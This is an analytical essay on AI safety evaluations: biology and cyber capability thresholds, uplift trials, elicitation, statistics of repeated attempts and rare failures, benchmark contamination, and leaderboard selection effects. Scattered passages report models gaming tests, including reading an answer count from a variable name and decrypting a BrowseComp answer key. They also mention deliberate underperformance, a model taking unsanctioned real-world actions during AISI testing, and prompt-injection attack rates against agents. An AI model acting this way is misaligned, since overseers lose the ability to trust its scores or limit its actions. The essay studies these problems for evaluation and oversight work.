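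The companies still want to rule out that their models have reached the upper thresholds. For its Critical threshold, OpenAI has four tests in which the model predicts the results of biology experiments, and Astra fell short on all of them. It came closest when predicting how well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy would assemble, scoring 0.53 against a mark of 0.60. On predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, it scored 0.40, also against 0.60. OpenAI thinks a low score on the protein task may indicate limited ability, because the task is more constrained than open-ended design.

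The marks are much less solid than the scores. OpenAI admits that setting one was difficult for three of the four tests, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It is also retiring two older tests whose flaws show how easily such tests go wrong. In one, a variable name in the test environment revealed how many correct answers each question had, and some interim versions of the model worked this out. The other used AI predictions to score answers, so a model could do well by reproducing the errors in those predictions.

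### What expert scores add

Google's June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave results on six tests of chemical and biological knowledge, and compared them only with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model was better than the old ones, but not how it compared with human experts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added published scores from human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

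Google concluded that the model did not consistently get people through the key stages of making a weapon. Expert-level scores can't establish that, so the conclusion had to come from Google's open-ended testing. Stein-Perlman points out that the company shared no results from that testing.

The comparison is a bit unfair to the experts, because on the virology test they had to find every correct statement, while Gemini had to pick a single answer, which is easier. Reed and colleagues show how much this can matter with another case, in which the easier version didn't show a newer model's improvement. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on that version. When SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

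Companies also compare their models with different experts. On the harder virology test, Anthropic uses the average expert's score (22%), while OpenAI uses roughly the 80th percentile (31%). The choice no longer matters much, because both companies' models score above 55%. But these figures compare a model with an expert taking the same test, and don't show whether a novice using the model could do the work.

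### Trials with people in a laboratory

According to METR (2026), o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That summer the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial to find out whether such models help beginners (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The trial gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

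Nobody taught the participants or gave them written procedures. They worked with a harmless virus and attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

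AI may still help, despite this result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a twofold effect, so the trial is poor evidence against one, though it is decent evidence against a tenfold effect.

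If the true effect is to multiply the success rate by 1.4, a 5% rate becomes 7%. Whether that is alarming depends on how many people would try, which no laboratory trial can measure.

The transcripts and surveys suggest why high benchmark scores didn't carry over. Models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

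Results were very different for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI did significantly better than those with only the internet, and even outperformed experts. So hands-on laboratory skill, the bottleneck OpenAI chose to focus on, does seem to be where AI helped least in 2025.

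Trials like these measure the effect on people directly, which a benchmark can't do, but they are slow. Active Site published in February 2026 on models from the previous summer, and much stronger ones have come out since. The participants were mostly undergraduates paid by the hour, and they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result also concerns novices, so it is relevant to CB-1 and High but has little to do with a team of experts developing something new.

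### Conclusions without a stated reason

In June 2025, Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, mainly complained that companies usually didn't explain why they concluded that their models lacked dangerous capabilities, even though the models often seemed to do well on the tests. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI said that the fourth was close to saturation. The company concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. It didn't say why it thought they couldn't do so already, or what result would have changed its conclusion.

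He found similar gaps elsewhere. Anthropic repeatedly observed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe. OpenAI said its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles, although one model had solved 70% of them. He also argued that weak elicitation made the models look less capable than they were. Reed and colleagues later checked three of the most detailed reports from that spring and found that none gave concrete conditions under which its conclusion would be false.

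The Active Site trial gives the companies some support. It included o3, and its participants got only modest help, so OpenAI may have been right that expert-level answers didn't make the model dangerous in a novice's hands. But OpenAI didn't have this trial in April 2025. Even if its conclusion was right, readers couldn't tell without an explanation, and Stein-Perlman objected to the lack of one.

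The autumn 2026 reports address part of the complaint. OpenAI now gives a mark for each biology test, says which tests are becoming less informative, and acknowledges that further laboratory trials could overturn its High rating. Anthropic sets marks for "notable capability" and lists the weaknesses it believes would keep a model below CB-2, its threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

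Neither company explains how it uses the marks to reach a decision. OpenAI concludes that Astra isn't Critical because it crossed none of the four marks, but doesn't say what it would conclude if a model crossed one or two. Anthropic's model crossed the marks on both automated CB-2 tests, and this didn't change the company's decision. That is consistent with Anthropic's view that such tests aren't sufficient, but the reader still doesn't know what evidence would be sufficient.

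### The CB-2 decision

When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it called its CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found modest gains and the same basic weaknesses. The model lacked new ideas and built on whatever framing the user supplied, even a bad one. It sometimes misreported what published studies had found, and it planned experiments that ignored stated limits on space and staff.

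One exercise provides evidence to the contrary. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. The biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have done the task without the model.

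Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario. CB-2 is about whether a model can substitute for scarce experts, so this result is some evidence against the company's conclusion. Anthropic responds that specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed details that the model missed, such as a trade-off between resistance genes. That is reasonable, and five teams working on crop protection can't settle the question. But it would help to know what result would have counted as substitution.

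The exercises continued with the next model, Mythos 5.2. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes from its card in November, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz thinks this small improvement is unlikely to have been the decisive one, but he isn't convinced that the method would identify the decisive one in advance.

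Anthropic judged Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to be below the CB-2 threshold, but it gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded biology safeguards as Mythos 5. The CB-2 label therefore matters less, because the safeguards are in place even if the judgement is wrong. In that case, the risk would depend on whether they are strong enough for a CB-2 model.

### Cyberattack and automated AI research

Testers of cyber capability can have a model carry out something very close to a dangerous attack, on isolated machines. OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system while OpenAI's experts supervised but gave no ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also found and exploited a flaw in the operating system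 within 12 hours.

A working attack shows, without a chain of assumptions, that the capability exists. In August, OpenAI said only that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability, but in September it concluded that Astra had reached it. That conclusion still required judgement, because the definition refers to "many" hardened systems and the attacks were on two. The security company Irregular, testing separately, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI resolved the doubt by choosing the more severe classification.

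Ruling out cyber capability is still hard. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers partly because it had not yet seen the model develop novel offensive capabilities, though it acknowledged that the model was getting closer to the upper tier. Not having seen a capability is weaker evidence than seeing it demonstrated, and how much weaker depends on how hard the testers tried to find it.

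For automated AI research, companies can observe models doing the real work, because their own staff use them every day. Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. The company has one unusually clear test for ruling out replacement, called CoBench. The model receives an old snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

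CoBench is also an imperfect measure, since Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower on it than Claude Opus 5, though Anthropic's impression is that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more useful for this kind of work. The company gives most weight to its staff's experience that the model isn't close to replacing them. METR, which had ten business days of access, reached a compatible view. It found the model below expert level on the tasks that needed the most judgement, and likely unable to fully automate projects lasting several weeks.

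Acceleration is harder for an outsider to assess because Anthropic has blacked out many of the relevant measurements in its public risk report. The company looks for a sustained doubling in its pace of progress due to AI and says it doesn't see one. When it again judged in November that its new model was below this threshold, Mowshowitz disagreed, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and potentially by as much as three. That estimate is close enough to the threshold that the blacked-out figures could determine whether Anthropic has crossed it.

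### Expert judgement and outside readers

The companies can reply that once most tests have saturated, the best method left is to ask experts to weigh many kinds of evidence. Anthropic has deliberately moved in this direction. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk. Anthropic argues that automated tests are short and carefully selected, so they can miss both a model's general usefulness and the difficulties of using it in a real laboratory.

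The Active Site trial supports this, because a fixed rule based on troubleshooting scores would probably have overestimated how much 2025 models helped novices. Experts can also report behavior that a score would not reflect, such as a model arguing for a bad plan until someone challenges it.

But the value of expert judgement depends on the experts and the conditions they work in, and readers see little of either. Two of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 on the same five-point scale. The third expert may have tried a harder problem, graded more strictly, or been worse at using the model. These explanations have different implications for risk, and outsiders can't tell which is right without the transcripts. Mowshowitz's agreement on CB-2 doesn't help much, since he relied on the company's own summary of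 the evidence.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because transcripts of experts planning biological attacks shouldn't be public. The results that would change a decision are less sensitive. On Anthropic's scale, a 4 means the model offered rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's, and the company reports that no expert has yet rated a model that highly. It could say how many 4s, from how many experts, would lead it to conclude that a model had crossed CB-2.

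## How test conditions and sample size change the result

The same model can get very different scores on the same task, depending on how testers set up the test and how many attempts they allow. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability in a test, through better prompts and tools, more attempts, more computing time or extra training. It matters most when a company wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because the model may fail a poorly set up test even though a determined user could bring out that capability.

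### What testers can change

Prompts are the easiest test condition to change. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, after prompting the model to reason step by step. Chan pointed out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that OpenAI's figures for rival models were obtained without this prompting. Under the same conditions as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4.

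Tools and software can matter much more, especially for agents. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes cyber tests from which Meta concluded that its model had no dangerous capabilities. Other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, and on one set of tests the score rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion was still right, but its tests hadn't given it good reason to believe it. More generally, Stein-Perlman complains that companies sometimes leave out a crucial tool, or record a failure when the model gave up early or put its answer in the wrong format, even though real users can fix such problems.

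Stein-Perlman also found that two testers got very different results for the same model. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.51 when METR tested it and 0.21 when Anthropic did. Its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's test. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic did warn that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, perhaps for a good reason, and thinks the company should have explained this.

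Time limits can also make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI's Astra needed 29 hours to break into a browser, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. A model can also score low because it underperforms on purpose, which more computing time would not fix.

The form of the question can also change the result. OpenAI's o3 beat o1 on the harder version of SecureBio's virology test but only tied it on the single-answer version, which Reed and colleagues think may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI could hardly have followed SecureBio's advice to use the harder version, because SecureBio published it only after the o3 report came out.

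None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined fully described its elicitation. Comparing companies was still difficult in September 2026. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, found that companies often test different things and may use different versions, tools or settings even on the same benchmark.

### One attempt, many attempts and every attempt

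Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Over k attempts,

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(success every time) = p^k

| Success rate on one attempt | At least once in ten | Every time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 80% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

The middle column is often the relevant one for a dangerous capability. A hacker who can run the model ten times and needs only one working attack will find a model with a 15% success rate fairly reliable. For a safeguard, the last column matters, because the model has to refuse every time. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, the probability that it fails at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

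Allowing more attempts can greatly increase a model's score. Google DeepMind first gave its model one attempt at its only test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Eight independent attempts, each with a 15% chance of success, would produce about the same increase. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI and Anthropic still allowed one attempt on such tasks in 2025, although Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten. It reasoned that developers can probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeds far more often.

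Scoring a model on the best of ten attempts can exaggerate the danger. This method makes sense if the user can tell which attempt worked and the failures have minor consequences. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, but a beginner growing a virus may not recognise the one good protocol among ten, and each mistake can waste weeks.

The formulas also assume that every task is equally hard. If a model always solves 15% of the tasks and never solves the others, its score stays at 15% however many attempts it gets. Most real results lie between these two cases. In tests for Anthropic's September card, Gray Swan, an AI security company, used an attacking program that made 200 prompt injection attempts on coding agents in each of 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had a 9.26%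 chance, it would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in all 40. So the attack worked quite often in some scenarios and never in nine of them.

Both figures are useful, and Anthropic now publishes both. A user whose agent meets one hidden instruction may care about the 9%, while someone defending a company against a persistent attacker should look at the 31 out of 40. Anthropic considers the test to deliberately favor the attacker, since real attackers don't know the exact setup and they risk detection with each attempt. For another set of attacks, the card lists the chance of a success within one, ten and fifteen attempts as 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% for Fable 5.1, and 0.6%, 4.9% and 6.5% for the older Fable 5.

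*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a study by Google researchers, measured the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When a family counted only if the model was right on every variant and every try, their average fell to 85.8%, with the best at 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model got right at least once and what it got right consistently ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

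These figures probably overstate how often models fail easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong. Humanity's First Exam also isn't a safety test, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. But a company's 97% refusal rate has the same ambiguity if each prompt was tried only once. The model could always refuse 97% of the prompts, or it could refuse every prompt 97% of the time. In the second case, an attacker can get an answer to any of them by asking repeatedly.

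### Which model the testers used

A company may test several of the versions of a model it saves during training. It usually also makes a "helpful-only" version, without the training that teaches the model to refuse. Testers need this version to measure capability, because a refusal hides what the model can do. In Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns, for example, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 got median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, while the fully trained model refused to take part. Someone who simply asked the fully trained model for help would be refused, but an attacker who got around the refusals could gain the capability reflected in the high scores.

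The choice of statistic matters. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at the highest difficulty and reported the median, but an operator who could run eight campaigns might care more about the best one.

Anthropic now states in its card which version each test used. Several of the biology scores come from an earlier helpful-only version, because refusals would have lowered the final model's scores. The helpful-only version also occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic thinks this made no significant difference to its conclusions. In tests of agents' behaviour, however, missing safeguards can make the public product look worse than it is. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra protections it uses in production, and the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

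When Fable 5.1's safety filters block a request, the product can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Gray Swan's coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% figure therefore describes the product fairly in that test, but it is very little evidence about Fable 5.1. The 369 requests may not be much evidence either, since the filters let them through and they may have contained easier attacks.

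Readers can work this out only because Anthropic published the breakdown. Anthropic also disclosed an error in earlier cards. Gray Swan had labelled some runs "without thinking", meaning without extended reasoning before the answer, but the models had been thinking because Anthropic had changed a default setting in its API, the interface that outside programs use to access the model. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to detect mistakes like this, which are easy to make.

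Test conditions can also affect the results of exercises with people. According to the November card for Mythos 5.2, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the teams in the biology exercise had "significant operational issues" with the products and tools. Anthropic says these weren't necessarily due to the model's ability. A real group with months to prepare might fix them, in which case the exercise would underestimate what the group could do.

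### Error bars

Every score is also an estimate from a limited sample. For n independent questions and a score of p, the usual measure of its uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

In 2026 Anthropic rewrote the software for its virology test, and the order of two models reversed. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 with the old software, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 with the new software. Anthropic doesn't regard the differences as meaningful, and the standard error formula supports that view. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. On a test of 300 questions, for example, a score near 0.57 would have a margin of between 5 and 6 points either way, which is larger than the 3- and 4-point gaps between the models.

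Repeating prompts makes the margin of error harder to calculate. Anthropic tested whether Claude refuses malicious coding requests by running 61 harmful prompts ten times each. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. If each model's 610 answers were independent, the margin of error for Mythos 5.1 would be 2.3 points, and its lead would look solid. But if the model responds to a given prompt the same way every time, the nine repeats add no information. The sample is then effectively 61 answers, the margin is 7.4 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

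Statisticians handle this with clustered standard errors, which account for how answers to the same or related questions tend to be right or wrong together. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to apply them to language models. Clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as simple ones, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations. A tester would need about nine times as much data to offset a threefold increase.

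The smaller margin is appropriate only for describing how Mythos 5.1 handles those 61 prompts. A safety claim is about harmful requests in general, so the choice of prompts is part of the uncertainty. Because both models faced the same prompts, and some are harder to refuse than others, Anthropic could compare the models more precisely prompt by prompt, but readers can't do this with only the two percentages.

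Detecting a small change in a rare failure requires a large test. A tester needs about 2,300 independent prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. Many safety tests have a few hundred, so "no significant difference from the previous model" often means only that the test was too small to find one.

Chan describes a case where the statistical method may have determined the result. OpenAI divided planning a biological attack into five stages and tested whether GPT-4 helped people with them. Experts with GPT-4 did better at all five stages, and students with it did better at three. OpenAI treated the stages as separate hypotheses, made the threshold for significance five times stricter, and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the stages are parts of one task, and that adding them together would have shown a significant effect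 for experts.

The correction OpenAI used is standard when researchers test many hypotheses and might report whichever one succeeds by chance. It reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real effect, which is usually the worse mistake in a safety test.

Reporting of margins of error has improved somewhat. Reed and colleagues found that in 2025 Google gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave none. Anthropic's September card has intervals in many places, but its tables often put the best score in bold with a note that the bolding ignores the margin of error, and the table for the 61 coding prompts gives no margins.

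### When a test finds no failures

A test with few runs can easily miss a rare failure, and it can also miss one that isn't especially rare. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking challenge 43 times with Mythos 5, with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off. In nine runs, or roughly one in five, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a single run would miss the behaviour 79% of the time, and ten runs would miss it about 10% of the time.

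If a test finds no failures at all, statisticians use the rule of three. When the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so

95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 test runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, ten million similar requests would produce 100,000 failures. To lower that limit to one in a million, a tester would need three million runs without a failure.

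Anthropic's test of election-related misuse has 300 harmful prompts. Fable 5 scored 100%, with no margin of error listed in the table. Mythos 5.1 scored 99.67%, or one failure, with a margin of 0.66 points. That margin extends past 100% because the usual formula works badly when failures are so rare. With no failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. Under the rule of three, which is more suitable here, Fable 5's failure rate on such prompts is probably below 1%.

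The rule is also less reliable when successful attacks cluster in a few scenarios. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browsing agent in 110 scenarios, with ten attacks in each. None succeeded with its strongest protections on. The upper limit on the success rate is about 0.3% if all 1,100 attempts are counted, but 2.7% if only the 110 scenarios are. The results without those protections suggest that 2.7% is closer to the truth. The 29 successful attacks all fell in 10 scenarios, but they would have been spread over about 26 if every attempt had been equally likely to succeed.

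A high upper limit on a model's failure rate doesn't necessarily mean a high one for the product. If a model wrongly answers 1% of harmful requests and a separate filter misses 1% of those answers, only one harmful request in 10,000 gets through. That assumes the two fail independently, and an attacker will look for requests that get past both. How much a given failure rate matters depends on the harm. A hundred thousand misleading leaflets would be bad, but a single workable plan for a biological weapon could be far worse. For harms that severe, a few hundred test runs without a failure are only weak evidence of safety.

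### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can learn more from the same prompts by measuring how likely each one is to cause a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test records only whether one answer was bad, so a prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 will almost always look as safe as one that it always refuses.

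If n users each send one prompt, and the prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula without the assumption that every attempt has the same chance. Much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a small test is unlikely to include the worst prompts that will turn up in use. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate the probabilities for those prompts from the highest ones in the test. They convert each of the ten highest probabilities, p, into a score, −log(−log p). For many kinds of distribution, the highest scores should rise in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the ten scores and extend it.

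In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 has a 10^−6 probability of eliciting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10^−4 probability. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the probability would be about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%, for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found no failures. With 100,000 prompts, someone who found the worst one and repeated it 60 times would expect about one harmful answer.

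Jones and colleagues tested the method on two of Anthropic's Claude models of the time and their base models, using requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried, the error in forecasting the worst prompt averaged 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler statistical model. The simpler model also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, and the new method 34%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they would falsely reassure a company.

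A forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten can still be more useful to a company deciding whether to release a model than test results that show no failures. It could show, for example, that a failure nobody has yet seen will probably appear within the first day of use. But the method has two weaknesses that more computing power won't remove. It relies on only ten prompts, so a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast. It also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those in use.

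That assumption fails when attackers improve. Gray Swan later trained its attacking program for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. The program's success rate against Fable 5.1 rose from 9.26% to 56.87%.

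## Training and selecting models to do well on the tests

AI companies run many of the same tests while building a model and before releasing it. They adjust the model's training based on what it gets wrong, and choose between versions partly by their scores. Good development depends on this, but it changes what the final score means, because the company may have spent months trying to raise that score.

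The risk is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made a version of this point in 1975. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this happens. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates them.

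| Form | How the score and the property come apart | Example in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is the property plus some error, so the highest score usually owes something to luck | Reporting the best of ten equally good versions |
| Extremal | The two go together in the ordinary range but not at the extremes | Reaching a near-perfect refusal score by refusing harmless requests too |
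| Causal | The two go together for some other reason, so raising the score directly does nothing for the property | Training on the test's own questions |
| Adversarial | Someone, or the model itself, manipulates the score | Finding and using the answer key |

Only the adversarial form requires someone to try to beat the test. The others can occur even when a developer wants an honest score. *EvalSafetyGap* warns that identifying the form behind a suspicious score requires evidence of the mechanism. The form matters because the remedies differ. For example, fresh questions will expose luck and memorised answers, but not a model that can infer what the testers want.

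### Answers in the training data

Contamination means that a test's questions or answers are in the model's training data, or in material the model can access during the test. It is often accidental, because companies train on huge amounts of public text and code, and popular tests are public.

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. It consists of 500 real problems from public Python projects, and a model passes if its code change satisfies hidden checks. OpenAI published this version of SWE-bench in 2024, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, the company stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

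OpenAI used one of its models to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out what they had memorized. For some problems, all three reproduced the original programmer's fix or exact details of the task. Given only a problem's ID number, Gemini produced the exact lines that had changed.

The benchmark also contained flawed problems, which made its first fault worse. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Some hidden checks rejected correct solutions because they required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned. A model trained on the original fix could reproduce the name. A model that failed all the flawed problems could score at most about 84%. The best published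 score was already 80.9%, so further gains would increasingly have reflected memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on the release notes of a later version of the software.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found less contamination, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the 30% estimate is right, models must have passed some of the broken tasks, either because the checks were too lax or because the models guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

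Models can also obtain answers during a test. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes a case from March 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, and decrypted the answer key. This is the adversarial form, and it can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

Contamination in a test of dangerous capabilities makes a model look more capable than it is, which at least overstates the risk. In a safety test, however, a model that has seen the harmful prompts together with approved refusals will look safer than it is.

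### Choosing the best of many versions

A company usually finishes development with several candidate versions of a model. Suppose it has ten that are equally good, and that each one's score differs from the truth by an independent random error. The highest score will on average be too high:

expected highest score ≈ true score + c × standard error

The value of c rises with the number of versions, from 0.56 for two to 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

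Suppose a company tests ten versions of a model on 300 harmful prompts and selects the one with the highest refusal rate. If each version's true refusal rate is 97%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, so the best of the ten will score about 98.5%. The company would then report a failure rate of about 1.5%, half the true rate of 3%, without misstating anything. If it tested that version on 300 new prompts, the score would probably fall back to about 97%.

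Real versions also differ in quality, so picking the one with the best score does some good. If the true differences between versions are about as large as the errors in their scores, half of the winner's lead over the average is real, and the company has picked a better model but overestimated how good it is.

Selection can have worse effects than this when a test's scores are occasionally very wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the effect is weak, and a higher score still generally means a better result. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, higher scores among the top scorers go with worse results. A model version that happened to learn a quirk of the scorer could produce such an error.

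On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and companies advertise high ranks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies could test many versions privately and choose which scores to publish. Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

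Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much luck could affect a model's score. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which ran the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It also said that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so their scores did not really differ. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because picking the highest score takes advantage of chance differences. The margins were about 21 points either way, so the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 21 points by luck.

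LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing, and their paper gives the result as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard.

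The site, now called Arena, has since changed its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies may still test many versions before release and receive the results privately. But if a model was first tested anonymously, its public score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including that Arena permanently publish every score and limit how many private versions a company can test, such as to three at a time. Still, fresh votes are the right way to make the listed score accurate, because any luck that helped the chosen version in private testing doesn't carry over to them.

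### Selection by safety tests

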